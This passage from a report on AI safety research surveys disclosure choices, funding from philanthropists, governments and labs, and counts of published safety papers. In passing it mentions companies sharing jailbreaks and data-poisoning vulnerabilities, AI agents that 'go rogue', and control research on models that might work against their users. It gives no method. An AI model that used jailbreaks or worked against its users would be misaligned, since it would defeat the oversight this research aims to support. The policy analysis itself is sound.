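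MIRI continued to publish some work after the announcement. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which came out four days later, listed several new posts on decision theory and the design of AI systems. But its *2018 in Review* (2019) confirmed that nondisclosure was now the default for its research overall. In December 2020, MIRI reported that the undisclosed research had largely failed, meaning that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. From 2024, MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research.

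It is hard to tell from this whether the secrecy was wise. MIRI may have kept something dangerous out of circulation, or it may have had nothing dangerous to hide. If other researchers had seen the work, they might have spotted the dead end sooner, or they might have ignored it. Donors had a similar problem because they were paying for research they mostly could not read. Shevlane and Dafoe list better monitoring of scientific investments as a benefit of publication, and a government agency spending taxpayers' money would find it harder than a private charity to do without that monitoring.

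### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

A researcher can release the general insight behind a piece of work, the detailed results, the code, the data, the trained model or an easy-to-use tool, and each helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that skilled attackers can rebuild the code from a good paper, so withholding the code mainly stops less skilled ones. Withholding a trained model mainly stops people who cannot afford to train their own, and neither measure does much to stop a wealthy government.

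Computer security researchers normally tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to write a patch before they publish. In the earlier example with 100 attackers, a private warning might get 90 percent of systems fixed. If the researcher then publishes nothing, the 20 attackers who found the flaw themselves carry out 2 successful attacks. If she publishes, 80 attackers carry out 8, unless the news persuades most of the remaining owners to fix their systems. On these numbers, publishing late is much better than publishing at once, but staying silent is better still, so the argument for eventual publication has to rest on other benefits. Developers can check for similar flaws in their own software, researchers can learn from the flaw, and a company that knows the publication date has a reason to fix it quickly.

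Another compromise is to publish a finding without the method. A tester can report that a safeguard failed, how often, and how serious the consequences could be, without explaining how to defeat it. This gives a regulator or a customer most of what they need. But other researchers cannot reproduce the result or spot the tester's mistakes, and an attacker still learns that the safeguard can fail. For a benchmark, a sensible version would be to publish the scoring rule and a few sample questions and keep the rest private. Anyone who had the scoring rule and knew the share of unsafe records could have found the flaw in R-Judge's headline score.

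Researchers can also share the full finding with people they trust. Grover's developers did this for several months, sending the largest version to researchers who asked by email, before they released it to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is a more formal arrangement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all its member companies have signed. It covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its later progress update:

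- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who might be behind an attack.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum says its members have also exchanged improved safety protocols. Sharing among members suits a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because each company can fix its own model before the method spreads.

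Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, so a member can keep an embarrassing finding to itself. The Forum's original mandate included sharing with governments and civil society, but the 2025 agreement is between companies. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how a developer might also brief a government agency on a new capability or on early results from its own tests, informally and by mutual agreement. It calls for clearer protections for companies that share.

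A harder problem with vetting is that the developer with the weakest safeguards may be outside the group. xAI and DeepSeek, for example, are not among the six members that Meserole named in June 2026. Members may have good reasons not to trust an outside developer with a collection of jailbreaks, but that developer's users can do just as much harm as their own.

### Who decides what is dangerous

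A company that calls its own finding too dangerous to publish may be protecting its profits, and there is some evidence that labs hold back safety work for commercial reasons. The term "information hazard" doesn't separate the two motives, because Bostrom's list of hazards includes the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property. He also warns that policies to restrict information "have often served special interests", and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that people with access to secrets owe much of their status and power to that access.

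Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons to keep research closed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a February 2026 brief on adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model without permission. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, and it is also a cheaper competitor to the original.

One reply is that a finding can be dangerous even if the company hiding it gains from doing so, as with instructions for building a weapon. MIRI had no product to protect, so fear of information hazards is not always an excuse. Academics have the opposite bias, because their careers depend on publishing. These are fair points, but they only show that secrecy is sometimes right. An outsider still has to decide whether to believe a given company when it says a finding is too dangerous to publish.

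What a company withholds, and from whom, gives some indication of its motives. Fear of misuse can justify keeping a jailbreak off the internet, but not withholding it from a government institute that can store it securely, or hiding the fact that a company skipped a test. The Forum's agreement counts modestly in its members' favour, because a company that cared only about beating its rivals would not share jailbreaks with them. But the members also have a selfish reason to share, because they all face the threat of regulation.

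Letting somebody else decide is more dependable. Bostrom suggests that outsiders should help choose which areas of knowledge to promote or hold back, since scholars are biased in favour of their own field. METR's arrangement with Anthropic does this in a limited way at one company, by allowing METR to object publicly to redactions. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and readers have to take METR's word about what a redaction covers, but METR does not profit from Anthropic's trade secrets. A government institute could do the same job, though governments have their own secrets and might want to use some of the findings.

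Some people would rather make no exceptions to openness. Bostrom notes that the strongest argument for nearly unlimited openness may itself be an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking are fragile, and each convenient exception makes the next one easier to excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe are much more willing to restrict publication, but they worry that doing so makes labs harder to hold to account, because open research lets people see what is going on inside them.

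## How much money goes to safety research, and from whom

AI companies seldom disclose what they spend on safety research, although they report their data centre spending to shareholders. Charitable funders and governments are more open, but their definitions of safety research vary, so adding up their figures does not give a reliable total.

### What private investment measures

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. The Financial Times compiled that figure after the companies' first-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

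The $725 billion measures these companies' capital spending, which pays for things that last for years, here mainly buildings, chips and power equipment. Research is only one of the uses. Some of the chips train new models or run experiments, but many others process customers' prompts, and some host websites that have little to do with AI. Most researchers' salaries do not count as capital spending.

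People also quote private-market investment, which is what investors pay for stakes in companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. It isn't research spending either. A start-up that raises $10 billion may spend it on researchers, salespeople or electricity, or leave it in the bank. If it rents chips from Microsoft, some of the $10 billion helps pay for a data centre already counted in the $725 billion, so adding the two measures counts that money twice.

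### Philanthropy

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and setting up organisations to increase the number of future researchers. They exclude biosecurity, which had received at least another $150 million by the time of the announcement.

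A commitment counts in full in the year the funder makes it, even if the grant runs for three years. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These commitments total more than $138 million, but if both organizations spend evenly, they will use about $58 million a year between them. Actual spending on research in 2026 will therefore probably be well below $1 billion, and money that Coefficient has already counted will fund some of the research done in 2027 and 2028.

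Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit set up in June 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts this at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to pass a little of the money to other groups, so some of it may also appear in their accounts.

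Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads Resolution. The organisation wants principled reasons to believe that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which underlie today's AI models. Resolution does not expect to prove one for neural networks, but it hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then change real training to meet those assumptions more closely.

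According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, exploratory work like this is the most likely to be underfunded. Resolution's founders believe that the labs' own safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They had an interest in saying so, because they were about to raise money for a different approach, but OpenAI has made a similar but milder point. Resolution plans to use AI systems for much of its mathematics and experiments, which is expensive. Its original target was $100 million to $150 million, and it may try to raise at least ten times that if the early work succeeds.

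A broader, informal tally of AI safety funders from August 2026 is based on public statements, and its compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | The funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Estimate: first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate: a guessed share of $1 billion in planned giving to all causes |
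| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of an announced range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate: the funder has not published a total |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | New fund; no basis given |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | Estimate: first half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Estimate: a plan to multiply early grants by ten |

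The tally lists $400 million in giving by Coefficient in 2025, while Coefficient reports $351 million, probably because the two figures cover different grants. The compiler added up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient counted only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so grants for AI policy would appear only in the tally. The $400 million could still be too low for the broader definition, because the compiler did not know how much Coefficient had given without announcing it.

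The definition problem is even clearer with the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its work on what it calls AI resilience includes model safety, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the $250 million would pay for AI safety research.

The 2026 column, taken at face value, adds up to about $1.8 billion, which includes some double counting because funders give to one another. Coefficient provided about three quarters of the 2025 total and would provide a little over half of the 2026 total.

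Most of Coefficient's money comes from one married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz made his fortune by co-founding the software company Asana and Facebook, now Meta, one of the four companies behind the $725 billion. The couple can change their minds faster than a legislature can, and researchers Coefficient turns down have few other funders of similar size to try. Resolution has no other funder yet.

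AI safety research lost a large donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the FTX Future Fund closed. The fund, which FTX's founders financed, had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August that year. Many recipients of its later grants had to return the money.

Newer money would make the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz and more dependent on the AI industry. According to Resolution, an "enormous influx" of charitable money may soon arrive through the OpenAI Foundation and following Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Fortunes made in AI depend on the labs' share prices, so a crash in AI stocks could shrink both charitable giving and the labs' own safety budgets. Donors can protect their giving by selling shares early. It is less clear whether people who owe their wealth to a lab will fund research that might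 embarrass it. Some probably will, since a number of them joined the labs because they were worried about AI.

### Governments

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest government institute with clear figures. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025) allots it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. A footnote describes this as enough to maintain current operations. The department advises treating its figures as a guide, and the institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office.

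Britain soon changed this plan. In October 2026, after the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had put governments under pressure (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), it promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money. If it were spread over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the institute's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it were all spent in one of those years, that year's budget would triple and the other two would stay at £60 million.

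How much of the same package counts as safety research depends on the definition. It contains £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory might limit the damage if somebody made a pathogen with an AI model's help, but it would be just as useful against an ordinary outbreak. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. This is certainly AI safety work, but it sounds more like emergency response than research.

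OpenAI and Anthropic will support the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If the credits are valued at the prices customers pay, counting them in full could overstate what the companies spend on safety, because running the models may cost them much less.

The United States spends much less through its equivalent body, CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million for fiscal 2026, unchanged from the previous two years. Coefficient recently took 12 days to approve an initial grant of the same size to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage other mathematicians to work on AI safety.

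CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), members of Congress seeking more money for CAISI cite its $10 million as part of the $55 million that NIST received for AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI work overall and "up to" $10 million of it through CAISI, so CAISI could receive less than $10 million.

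Politicians from both parties think CAISI needs more money. A bill in the House of Representatives would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects the real need to be nearer $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. The slides for NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) give a slightly different starting figure for CAISI's budget, $11 million, which would rise to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The stated aims are to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and keep the country ahead of foreign competitors. Some of the money would presumably still pay for safety testing, but the budget line doesn't show how much.

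Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The official figures suggest that the UK institute has about eight times CAISI's funding, with £60 million (about $80 million) compared to $10 million. This conversion uses the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant to a British fund (£5.6 million for $7.5 million). Transformer may have used different years or counted different things.

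Where figures exist, other countries' institutes have even smaller budgets. Australia's has A$29.9 million over four years. AAP's *AI on a budget* reported that only A$3.5 million of this was for the financial year in which the article appeared. Canada also has an AI safety institute, and both countries help pay for the Alignment Project, an international research fund run from Britain.

General science agencies also fund safety research, but this money is the hardest to count because it is rarely labelled as such. The US National Science Foundation received $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, and the White House has requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Those totals cover many fields of science. One clearly labelled safety programme, in 2023 and 2024, was worth $20 million, of which Open Philanthropy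 supplied $5 million.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky projects, has a programme called Safeguarded AI that aims to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. The department's plan gives ARIA as a whole £220 million for 2026/27. Counting all of it as safety funding would raise the British total from the AI Security Institute's £60 million to £280 million, but excluding it entirely would leave out Safeguarded AI. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, presents the same problem on a larger scale.

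### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project combines public, charitable and corporate money. The AI Security Institute set it up in July 2025 with just over £15 million to fund independent research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. New backers had added £12 million by February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists most of them but gives an amount only for OpenAI, so readers cannot work out from it how much of this government programme the taxpayer funded.

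The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, or about one in 13. The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one on criteria including relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final selection, which covers eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average around £450,000. Some projects also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

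The winners are a varied group. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, hoping this will make it less likely to deceive anyone. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that settles on solutions according to a known probability distribution, which might make its results easier to predict and steer.

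Few of these projects would improve a product next year, which fits the reasons OpenAI gives for contributing. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that labs are well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but that in many other kinds of useful research "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Although it could have done the work itself, OpenAI wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. This is close to Nelson's case for funding basic research outside industry.

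OpenAI also says that its money does not influence which projects the fund selects. That is believable for the first round, because reviewers had already vetted the proposals and OpenAI's grant increased the number the fund could afford. The risk of influence is greater later, when a fund that hopes for another donation has a reason to avoid projects that would annoy the donor. Having multiple backers and outside scientists on the advisory board gives some protection, though several backers are AI companies with similar interests and the board also has a member from Google DeepMind.

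In February, the institute and the department both promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The team that had been distributing the project's £27 million for the government had lost several people. Irving and two colleagues from the institute's alignment team are among the founders of Resolution, which has $160 million (about £119 million) from Coefficient for its own research. Their departures may be unrelated to the lack of a second round.

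An earlier British scheme was much smaller. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes grants of up to £200,000 for 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and public institutions from AI-related risks, so the scheme cost at most £4 million.

### What companies spend on their own research

The labs' internal spending is the largest gap in the figures, and it may well exceed all other safety research funding combined. When OpenAI announced its £5.6 million grant, it wrote that it invests "heavily" in its own alignment and safety research but gave no amount.

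Outsiders have to guess how much companies spend on safety research from the number of staff. An informal estimate from 2023 put the total for four companies at about $32 million a year, with a plausible range from $19 million to $54 million. It was based on the assumption that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had 5 to 20 people working on risks from advanced AI, Anthropic had 10 to 40, and Conjecture, a London start-up, had 5 to 15. Each person was assumed to cost the company about twice their salary, based on the ratio of total costs to wages at two safety nonprofits.

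Those numbers are now out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to move 100 or more people to safety projects. At the 2023 estimate of $600,000 a year per Anthropic employee, they would cost at least $60 million a year, nearly twice the earlier total for all four companies. They are also in addition to the safety staff Anthropic already had. Many of them may do security or engineering work that does not count as research, but pay at the labs has probably risen too. Total spending by the leading labs could plausibly be in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

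A better estimate would have to include computing costs as well as salaries. The 2023 method covers computing power only to the extent that the nonprofits it uses for comparison paid for it, and a frontier lab uses far more. If a lab spends a month retraining a model to stop it from deceiving users, the computing could cost more than the researchers' salaries. Because that work also improves the product, a company could truthfully report a large or small safety budget, depending on whether it counted such work as safety spending.

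Good staff counts are also scarce outside the labs. The AI Security Institute says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 people in two years. Both compete with the labs for researchers. Resolution offers much more than nonprofits and universities usually pay, though it cannot match the shares that a lab gives its employees. Spending figures can therefore overstate growth in the number of researchers. If a funder triples its budget while the cost of a researcher doubles, it can hire only 50% more researchers.

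### The figures together

| Payer | Period | Amount | What it covers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving's own total; commitments, often for several years |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same | Forecast by the funder |
| Eight other philanthropic funders | 2026 | About $780 million | Varies; some include biosecurity or the welfare of AI systems | Rough; mostly estimates, with double counting |
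| UK AI Security Institute | 2026/27 | £60 million | The whole institute, including testing | Official plan, before the extra £120 million |
| US CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Testing and standards | Good; Congress set it as an upper limit |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Four years | A$29.9 million | The whole institute | Press report from AAP |
| Alignment Project | First round | £27 million | Grants for alignment research only | Official; mixes public and private money and overlaps with other rows |
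| Four AI companies | 2023 | About $32 million | Staff working on risks from advanced AI | Guesswork, and out of date |

Philanthropy appears to give much more to safety research than governments do. On these figures, the three national institutes together spend less than $100 million a year, even if all their work is counted as research. Britain's extra money will narrow the gap somewhat, and counting all university grants would narrow it further.

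People who think safety is neglected often compare its funding with total spending on AI. The philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, which is about 0.25 percent of the $725 billion the four big companies planned to invest.

The two figures measure very different kinds of spending. The $1.8 billion is partly pledges that recipients will spend over several years, and it pays mostly for people, computing time and organisations. The $725 billion buys equipment that will serve customers for years, and it includes some cloud computing unrelated to AI. The ratio also leaves out government money and, more importantly, the labs' own safety research. Including that research could change the ratio a lot, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

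Even an accurate ratio would not show that there is too little safety research. Some of the work is cheap, such as Chen and colleagues' automated experiments on small models. In the five-lab example, the best amount of research would stay at $2 billion if the labs doubled their spending on chips. More chips may lead to more dangerous models, which would raise the best amount, but there is no reason to expect it to rise in proportion to chip spending. Safety funding has also grown quickly. The Centre for Effective Altruism put it at about $9 million in 2017, less than Coefficient has just given to a single mathematician's new institute. Giving safety 1 percent of what the four companies invest would cost about $7 billion a year, four times what the philanthropic funders expect to give, and there is no economic reason to choose 1 percent over 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

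## How much safety research is published, and by whom

Papers are easier to count than money because anyone can look them up, but estimates of safety's share of AI research range from 2 percent to more than 12 percent. The estimates cover different years, rely on different definitions of safety and use different sets of AI papers for comparison.

### Two percent or eight

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research from 2018 to 2023. Safety papers made up 0.3 percent of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026, according to a 2026 count.

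ETO trained a classifier to search a database of academic articles for safety research, which it defined broadly on purpose to include security and related concerns. The classifier found about 45,000 articles. If those are 2 percent of all AI articles in the database, the total is roughly 2.25 million, about a hundred times as many as the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes flags the wrong articles, and because safety articles are rare, even a low error rate can inflate the count substantially. If it wrongly flagged one in every 200 of the other articles, about 11,000 of the 45,000, or a quarter, would be errors. The count also includes only articles with English titles and abstracts, and excludes research that stayed private.

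For the conference count, a language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four classes: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. This definition of safety is narrower than ETO's, since a paper on biased hiring decisions or on chatbots that make things up would normally go in another class. The set of papers is also much more selective, because these conferences accept only 20 to 30 percent of submissions.

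| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The two estimates appear to conflict mostly because they cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, 215 of the 22,661 papers the conferences accepted were about safety, or just under 1 percent. That is about half of ETO's 2 percent for nearly the same period, and ETO's broader definition could easily account for the difference. The conference share rose to 6.4 percent for 2024 to 2026, which ETO's estimate does not cover.

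The conference count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. It also relies on abstracts, in which authors choose what to emphasise. Ren and colleagues expected researchers to present capability work as safety work when a funder wanted safety research, and researchers could do the same when a conference wants it. Relabelling may explain some of the rise from 9 papers to 999, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

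A single choice of definition can also change the totals a great deal. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from a table of documented events, counts 25 preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The 2025 figure is more than twice the total number of safety papers that the three conferences accepted that year. The technique began as safety research and is now standard practice, so one could reasonably count all of those preprints or hardly any of them.

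### Who writes the papers

In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, 21 percent of safety articles had an author at an American organisation and 12 percent had one at a Chinese organisation. The American share was 30 percent in the earlier data, which ran to 2023, but the difference is weak evidence of a trend because ETO has probably changed its data or its classifier. Thirty percent of the earlier release's 45,000 articles is about 13,500, while the newer data contain only 11,829 American articles. With an unchanged method, the newer count should be higher, because it replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024.

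Universities and research institutes take eight of the top ten places on ETO's list of organisations, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles and Tsinghua with 588. Among companies, Microsoft has 326 articles, and the German engineering company Bosch is in the top ten with 93. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. Their absence partly reflects ETO's broad definition, and perhaps also that they publish a lot of research on their own websites.

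The conference count also included a search of the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. Dedicated safety organisations therefore publish far more than they used to, but about 85 percent of the increase came from papers without such a link. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, which is too few to change that conclusion.

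Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers since 2019, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total, since some papers may have had authors from more than one lab. The labs led only some of these papers. DeepMind led 42, behind MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, with 48, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46. The ranking favours Mila somewhat, because the counting method made it easier for a nonprofit than for a company to be credited with leading a paper.

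Papers without a link to a tracked organisation also needed funding. The funders reported in the count are all philanthropic. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These figures probably don't distinguish a professor's paper written on a government grant from one written without a grant.

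*A Genealogy of AI Safety* measures government support in dollars by adding up individual grants, and finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It leaves out donors' overall totals and pledges, which is one reason philanthropy looks larger in the budgets described earlier. Grants don't reliably show who paid for this year's papers, because the research they fund may take years to appear and some of it never does. Public money could therefore have paid for much or very little of the work behind the 804 papers in 2026 without a tracked link.

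### What the papers are about

Nearly three quarters of the conference papers fall under four topics. Interpretability accounts for 657 papers, and training models to behave as intended accounts for 457. Another 298 are on adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to mislead them), and 286 are on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults).

Other topics are nearly absent:

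- Control, which means getting useful work safely from a model that might be working against its users, has 9 papers.
- Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, have 5.
- Biological risk has 3.
- The welfare of AI systems has 2.

A low number of papers may mean that few people work on a topic, or that they publish elsewhere. Biologists have their own journals, and some findings about biological weapons should not be published at all. The classifier also gave each paper only one topic, so a paper on watching an untrusted model for sabotage might count as monitoring, which has 53 papers, rather than control.

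These figures only partly fit the claim in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that exploratory research is the kind most likely to be neglected. The paper's examples include interpretability and control research, meaning work on untrusted models. Interpretability is now the most published safety topic at these conferences, and control research hardly appears. One possible reason for the difference is that anyone can do interpretability on a small open-weight model, while control research is more useful when the researcher knows how a lab deploys its agents.

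### What companies choose to study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six leading American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, it identified 1,178, or 12.5 percent, as being about safety and reliability. This share is higher than the other estimates, probably because it includes reliability research and is calculated only from papers on generative AI, which most safety researchers now study.

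Many of these papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent).

The companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities do most of the work on bias. Strauss and colleagues are mainly worried about what happens after release, when models give medical advice or help people write propaganda. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety, for terms related to such risks. They found them in 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'.

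| Risk area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

The universities published 2.3 papers on generative AI for every one from the companies. On misinformation the ratio was more than six to one, but on accuracy the companies published nearly as many papers as the universities. This roughly fits the commercial view, since errors annoy paying customers and chatbot-written propaganda mostly misleads people who aren't customers. Strauss and colleagues think ideology also plays a part, because many researchers at the labs worry more about catastrophes caused by the model itself than about how people use it.

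The numbers in the table are small and the search was crude. For medicine, it used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about a model that gives patients the wrong dose. The search also could not find work that companies do but never write up, such as the filters on their live products.

The companies look much more important when measured by citations than by number of papers. Their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. But a few famous papers can greatly change such totals. The data apparently omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters.

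### The labs' own lists

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looked only at work listed on three labs' websites: 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model used each item's title to classify whether it was about safety, and a statistical model estimated how the share of safety work changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly, from a lower level, at DeepMind. It clearly fell at Anthropic, which is surprising given the company's reputation for safety.

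The falling share of safety posts at Anthropic may reflect changes in what it puts on its website more than changes in its research. If a company published 9 safety posts out of 12 in one year and 15 out of 30 a few years later, the share would drop from 75 to 50 percent even though the company published two thirds more safety posts. Anthropic now has a large coding business, and posts about it would lower the safety share in this way.

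Comparing the labs is even riskier because DeepMind's list consists of papers, many on narrow technical subjects, while the other two consist of posts that a company thought worth showing to the public. It is also hard to tell from a title how much work went into the research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* acknowledges that its biggest flaw is treating every item as equal.

An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, ran into a similar problem. It let each company decide what counted as a paper, so it included Anthropic's informal updates on its interpretability research, which Anthropic's website linked to as a paper. This rule is defensible, but it means a company can raise its count by labeling informal work as papers.

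### What companies disclose about their models

A company can publish plenty of research and still say little about its own products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their main model:

- 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, chips, energy and labour.
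- 30 cover the model itself, including tests for risks, whether outsiders could repeat those tests, and how the company guards against theft of the weights.
- 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, how the company reports misuse, and whether it promises not to sue good-faith testers.

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

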